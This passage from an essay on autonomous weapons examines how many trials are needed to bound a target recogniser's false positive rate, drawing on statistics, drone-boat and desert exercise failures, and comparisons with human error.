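Suppose a recogniser makes no errors in $n$ independent trials. Its true error rate could still be above zero, since a recogniser with error rate $p$ gets through all $n$ trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

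By the statistical rule of three, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without an error to support a claim that the error rate is no higher than one in 1,000. If one error occurs, the total needed rises to about 4,700 trials, and with two errors it rises to about 6,300.

For the false positive rate, every one of those trials must involve a protected person or object, because correctly recognising three thousand tanks provides no evidence of how often the system would mistake a bus for a target.

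The trials must also be independent. Developers who photograph 30 buses 100 times each have 3,000 images, but a network that misreads one picture of a bus will probably misread others of the same bus. With $m$ images per vehicle and a correlation of $\rho$ between errors on the same vehicle, $n$ images are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 3,000 images count as about 59 trials, and a perfect score supports a limit of only about 5%.

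The number of trials needed grows quickly with the number of conditions tested. If ten conditions matter and each has two values, such as day or night, wet or dry ground, and clear air or smoke, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. A developer who wants to establish the same limit for each combination separately needs about 3.1 million error-free trials.

The developer could instead spread 3,000 trials at random over all the combinations and report one average error rate. But each combination makes up only 0.098% of the total, so a recogniser could fail every time in one of them and still have an average error rate below 0.1%. A commander whose attack fell in that combination could not tell from the average that the recogniser would fail.

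Test designers can run fewer tests by covering every pair of values for any two conditions instead of every combination of all the conditions. For ten two-valued conditions, six combinations are enough. In the first, every condition takes its first value. Each condition then takes its second value in three of the other five combinations, with a different set of three for each condition. This is possible because there are ten ways to choose three out of five. Any two of these sets share at least one combination, so the two second values occur together. Each set also includes a combination that the other lacks, so both mixed pairs occur. The first combination covers the remaining pair, in which both conditions take their first value.

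Testing six combinations 3,000 times each takes 18,000 trials, compared with 3.1 million for all 1,024. But this saving depends on the assumption that errors come from one or two conditions at a time. If a recogniser mistakes an ambulance for an armoured vehicle only at night, in smoke and from a steep angle, the six combinations may not include those three conditions together. Testing all 1,024 would include them, but would still cover only the conditions that somebody thought to list.

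### When fighters are few among many civilians

How low the false positive rate needs to be depends on what share of the people present are civilians. Suppose a drone examines 1,000 people, of whom 20 are fighters, and its recogniser correctly marks 19 of them (95%) as fighters. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also marks about 10 of the 980 civilians, so about a third of its marks are wrong. At 5%, it marks 49 civilians, so most of its marks are wrong.

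With $\pi$ for the share of fighters, $d$ for the share of them that the recogniser marks and $f$ for the false positive rate, the general formula is

$$\text{share of marks that are wrong} = \frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}$$

The table combines this with the rule of three. The last column gives the number of independent, error-free trials on civilians that would support each rate as an upper limit.

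| False positive rate | Civilians wrongly marked | Share of marks that are wrong | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49 | 72% | 60 |
| 1% | about 10 | 34% | 300 |
| 0.1% | about 1 | 5% | 3,000 |

A developer could truthfully advertise the recogniser in the middle row as 99% accurate on civilians. Some commanders might accept the result in the bottom row, but it depends on there being 20 fighters. If there were only 2, the same recogniser would mark about 2 fighters and 1 civilian, and a third of its marks would again be wrong. Reducing that share to 5% would require a false positive rate of 0.01%, and supporting that rate would take about 30,000 error-free trials.

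An operating envelope should therefore include how common fighters are, along with the weather and the terrain. This is awkward because the commander is often trying to find out how many fighters are in a town.

### Drone boats that stalled

In 2025 and 2026 the US military tested autonomous and remotely piloted machines in conditions more demanding than a laboratory's. The trials did not measure discrimination, but they showed what else can go wrong when a machine is used by people other than its makers.

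In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on the American company Anduril's Lattice software. Boats rejected their inputs and idled, and personnel worked through the night to tow them ashore. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces this account from the Wall Street Journal, which does not make clear whether every boat stalled. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number that stalled at "over a dozen". In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and vetted immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

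Reuters reported in August 2025 on two accidents involving boats from another maker, BlackSea. In a July test off California with two drone boats, one from BlackSea and one from its rival Saronic, one boat stalled unexpectedly. While officials tried to fix the software, the other boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both makers declined to comment.

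If that account is right, the fault was partly in the connection between the companies' products, and testing each product separately might not have revealed it. Patriot's safety in 2003 similarly depended on the links between batteries as well as on the rules in each computer.

Responding to critics, Anduril admitted that "we do fail … a lot" and said it runs thousands of tests a year to find faults, according to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company also said that engineers fixed the boats' software before testing resumed, and that large exercises are the right place for such problems to come up.

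Anduril has a point, because a programme that never has a failure is probably testing too gently, and a crash over an empty range is far better than one in war. But the company told Reuters only that crashes of its Altius drone were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and Reuters could not determine how many Altius flights had failed, so this information does not give a failure rate. Testing to find faults also differs from testing to estimate an error rate, because each fix changes the system. An estimate requires a final version and trials whose results are not used to improve it.

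### Heat and lost links in the Mojave

In July 2026 the Army took nearly 100 technologies to Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert, for a ten-day exercise called Project Convergence Capstone 6. Soldiers fought a simulated enemy in temperatures above 100°F (38°C). The division kept contractors out of the training area so that soldiers would have to solve problems themselves.

DefenseScoop interviewed soldiers there for *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026). Sergeant Ramontez Bennett, who flew Anduril's Bolt-M attack drone, said it overheated if it stayed in the air too long, although hovering to look for targets was part of its job. Other soldiers lost connection to their drones when the drones passed behind ridges higher than those around their base in Colorado. The simulated enemy's jammers disrupted the video until operators flew higher. Soldiers often flew the drones much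 shorter distances than the makers advertised, partly because they had to share the airspace.

Besides affecting drones, the heat slowed satellite internet terminals, which soldiers cooled with wet T-shirts, according to Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026). Servers overheated too, and batteries ran down and failed, according to Kommersant's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The Army said it had known some of the equipment's limits beforehand. A brigadier general in charge of the network asked whether simple workarounds might be better than paying four times as much for hardened equipment.

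Anduril acknowledged the Bolt-M's overheating and said it was speeding up changes to procedures, software and cooling. Teledyne, which makes another of the drones, called one soldier's complaint about a delay "suspect" and said the operators had received very little training. With no contractors present, it was hard to tell immediately whether a problem came from the drone or its operator.

Some things went well. The shared picture showing the locations of soldiers and the perceived enemy "really worked", the division's commander said, according to Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026). Scouts could see further without exposing themselves, and one platoon that had lost most of its vehicles kept destroying enemy vehicles with drones.

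The soldiers identified the targets themselves from video, so the exercise provides no false positive rate for any software, but it is relevant to how a recogniser should be tested. An overheated processor usually slows down to avoid damage, and a recogniser running on one might examine fewer images during an approach. A test on stored pictures in an air-conditioned laboratory would not include that effect. Desert heat caused this much trouble even though it is about the easiest condition to foresee, since American forces have fought in it for decades.

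### Comparing machines with people

People misidentify targets too. They kept the Minab school on a target list, and the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner even though their own system had correct data. If machines made fewer such mistakes, requiring them to be nearly perfect before they are used would lead to more civilian deaths. Machines may do better in some respects because they don't get tired or angry. A drone also has no life to protect, so its designers can have it wait for a second look where a frightened soldier would shoot.

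The claim that a machine errs less than people is a strong objection to demanding perfection, and comparison with people is the right standard. But the claim still needs testing, because it is a prediction about error rates. Suppose people wrongly mark 1% of civilians as targets in some situation and a machine marks 0.5%. Testers would need about 3,700 independent trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a one-sided test at the usual 5% level. They would also have to use the same scenes for both, and give the people the time pressure and poor video they would have in war.

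Sometimes the better comparison is with another weapon. An army that cannot send a drone may fire unguided rockets, which have no target recognition. A drone with a mediocre recogniser could well kill fewer civilians than a rocket barrage on the same street. But the army could also use the drone for attacks it would not attempt with rockets, so the comparison has to include how often each weapon would be used.

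An average error rate does not show how likely errors are to occur together. Soldiers differ in training and eyesight, so their mistakes are partly independent, while drones running the same network share its weaknesses. If the network takes a certain type of ambulance for a troop carrier, every drone that meets that ambulance may make the same error on the same day. A fleet of drones can therefore pose a very different risk from a group of soldiers with the same average error rate, and a commander should want a stricter limit for the fleet.

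### Confining the weapon to tested conditions

A narrow operating envelope can provide much of a weapon's robustness, and step 3 of the argument allows for this. If an army fixes seven of the ten conditions, for example by using a weapon only by day, in clear air and in open country, the other three combine in only eight ways. Testing all eight combinations to the one-in-1,000 limit would take 24,000 error-free trials. A weapon that attacks only large warships in an empty stretch of sea might need testing in even fewer combinations.

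For weapons of that kind, this seems to me the most practical approach. It works only if the army can tell that a particular attack is inside the envelope and keep it there until the weapon strikes. A clock and a navigation system can enforce limits on time and place, as runtime assurance does for an aircraft's altitude, but they cannot detect that refugees have started to cross the open country. Either a person has to watch for refugees or a sensor has to recognise them, in which case the sensor's error rate in those conditions matters.

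Even a small share of encounters in untested conditions can greatly raise the false positive rate. In the earlier example, 5% of the civilians the weapon met were in untested conditions, so its false positive rate could have been 5.1%, about 50 times the tested rate. To guarantee a rate below 0.2% without knowing how the weapon performs in untested conditions, the army would have to keep the share of civilians met in such conditions to about 0.1%.

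Commanders will also be tempted to exceed the limits. A temperature limit of 100°F would have grounded drones on many afternoons at Fort Irwin, when the soldiers needed them. The soldiers' wet T-shirts were a sensible improvisation for an antenna, but a comparable improvisation with a self-targeting weapon would take it outside the conditions in which anyone had measured its errors. According to Just Security, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. Such limits are easy to lift in a crisis. Building a limit into the weapon makes it harder to lift, but an enemy who learns of it can fight in conditions outside it.

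Even when a weapon is kept within its envelope, no two fields or groups of farmers are the same, so the recogniser still has to be robust to those differences. Confinement is worth using because it reduces how much robustness the weapon needs.

### The cost of waiting for proof

Testing takes time, and a ban could permanently keep a safer weapon out of use. Anduril quotes the view that an "85 percent solution" today is "infinitely better" than a perfect one that arrives too late. Its experience in Ukraine gives this view some support. Early in the war, its Altius and Ghost drones struggled against electronic warfare, which left many drones hitting their targets only 10 to 15% of the time. Anduril then redesigned Ghost using feedback from Ukrainian units, and says the new version met its performance standards there.

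Waiting to field a new weapon saves civilians if it turns out worse than what it replaces, but leads to more deaths if it turns out better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon has an even chance of halving civilian deaths or doubling them. Fielding it untested would raise expected deaths by 25%, since $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.25$. If the chance of halving them were 80%, expected deaths would fall by 20%, and a long delay would be hard to justify. The case for fielding quickly is therefore strongest for a modest change to a weapon the army already understands, and weakest for a new recogniser untried in that kind of town.

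An army can also avoid much of the delay by fielding the drone with a person choosing each target, while the recogniser only records what it would have marked, for analysts to check later. This is slower than full autonomy and requires a working radio link, or at least a drone that comes home, so it won't suit an army that faces heavy jamming. But it produces the evidence that the directive's "sufficient confidence" requires, from the conditions in which the weapon will be used.

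The 85% figure was about military capability in general, so it would be unfair to read it as a proposed standard for sparing civilians. If the remaining 15% were a false positive rate, the drone would wrongly mark 147 of the 980 civilians in the earlier example. An army can reasonably accept a drone that misses some targets but refuse one that attacks that many civilians, so it needs separate standards for the two errors.

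### Robust and still wrong

Before anyone relies on a machine's discrimination, it must be robust, at least across the conditions its operating envelope allows. But robustness is not enough. A recogniser that marks 30% of civilians as targets in summer, in winter and in smoke is robust, because its performance is the same in all three conditions. A recogniser that reliably finds civilian propane tanks because they are on its target list is also robust.

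A harder problem is that most tests score recognition, such as whether a system identifies a vehicle's type, when they should score whether it correctly judges the vehicle's lawful status. Anybody can check a vehicle's type, but pictures of identical pickups do not show which ones carry ammunition, and running more trials in more climates would not supply that information.

The machine might do better with other information, such as where each truck had been that morning. Testers would then have to reproduce that information too, including its gaps and outdated entries, and find out independently what each truck was carrying. For some cases they would also need lawyers to decide the correct answer. If two competent lawyers disagreed about 10% of the cases, a score of 99% against one lawyer's answers would partly measure how well the machine had learned that lawyer's opinions.
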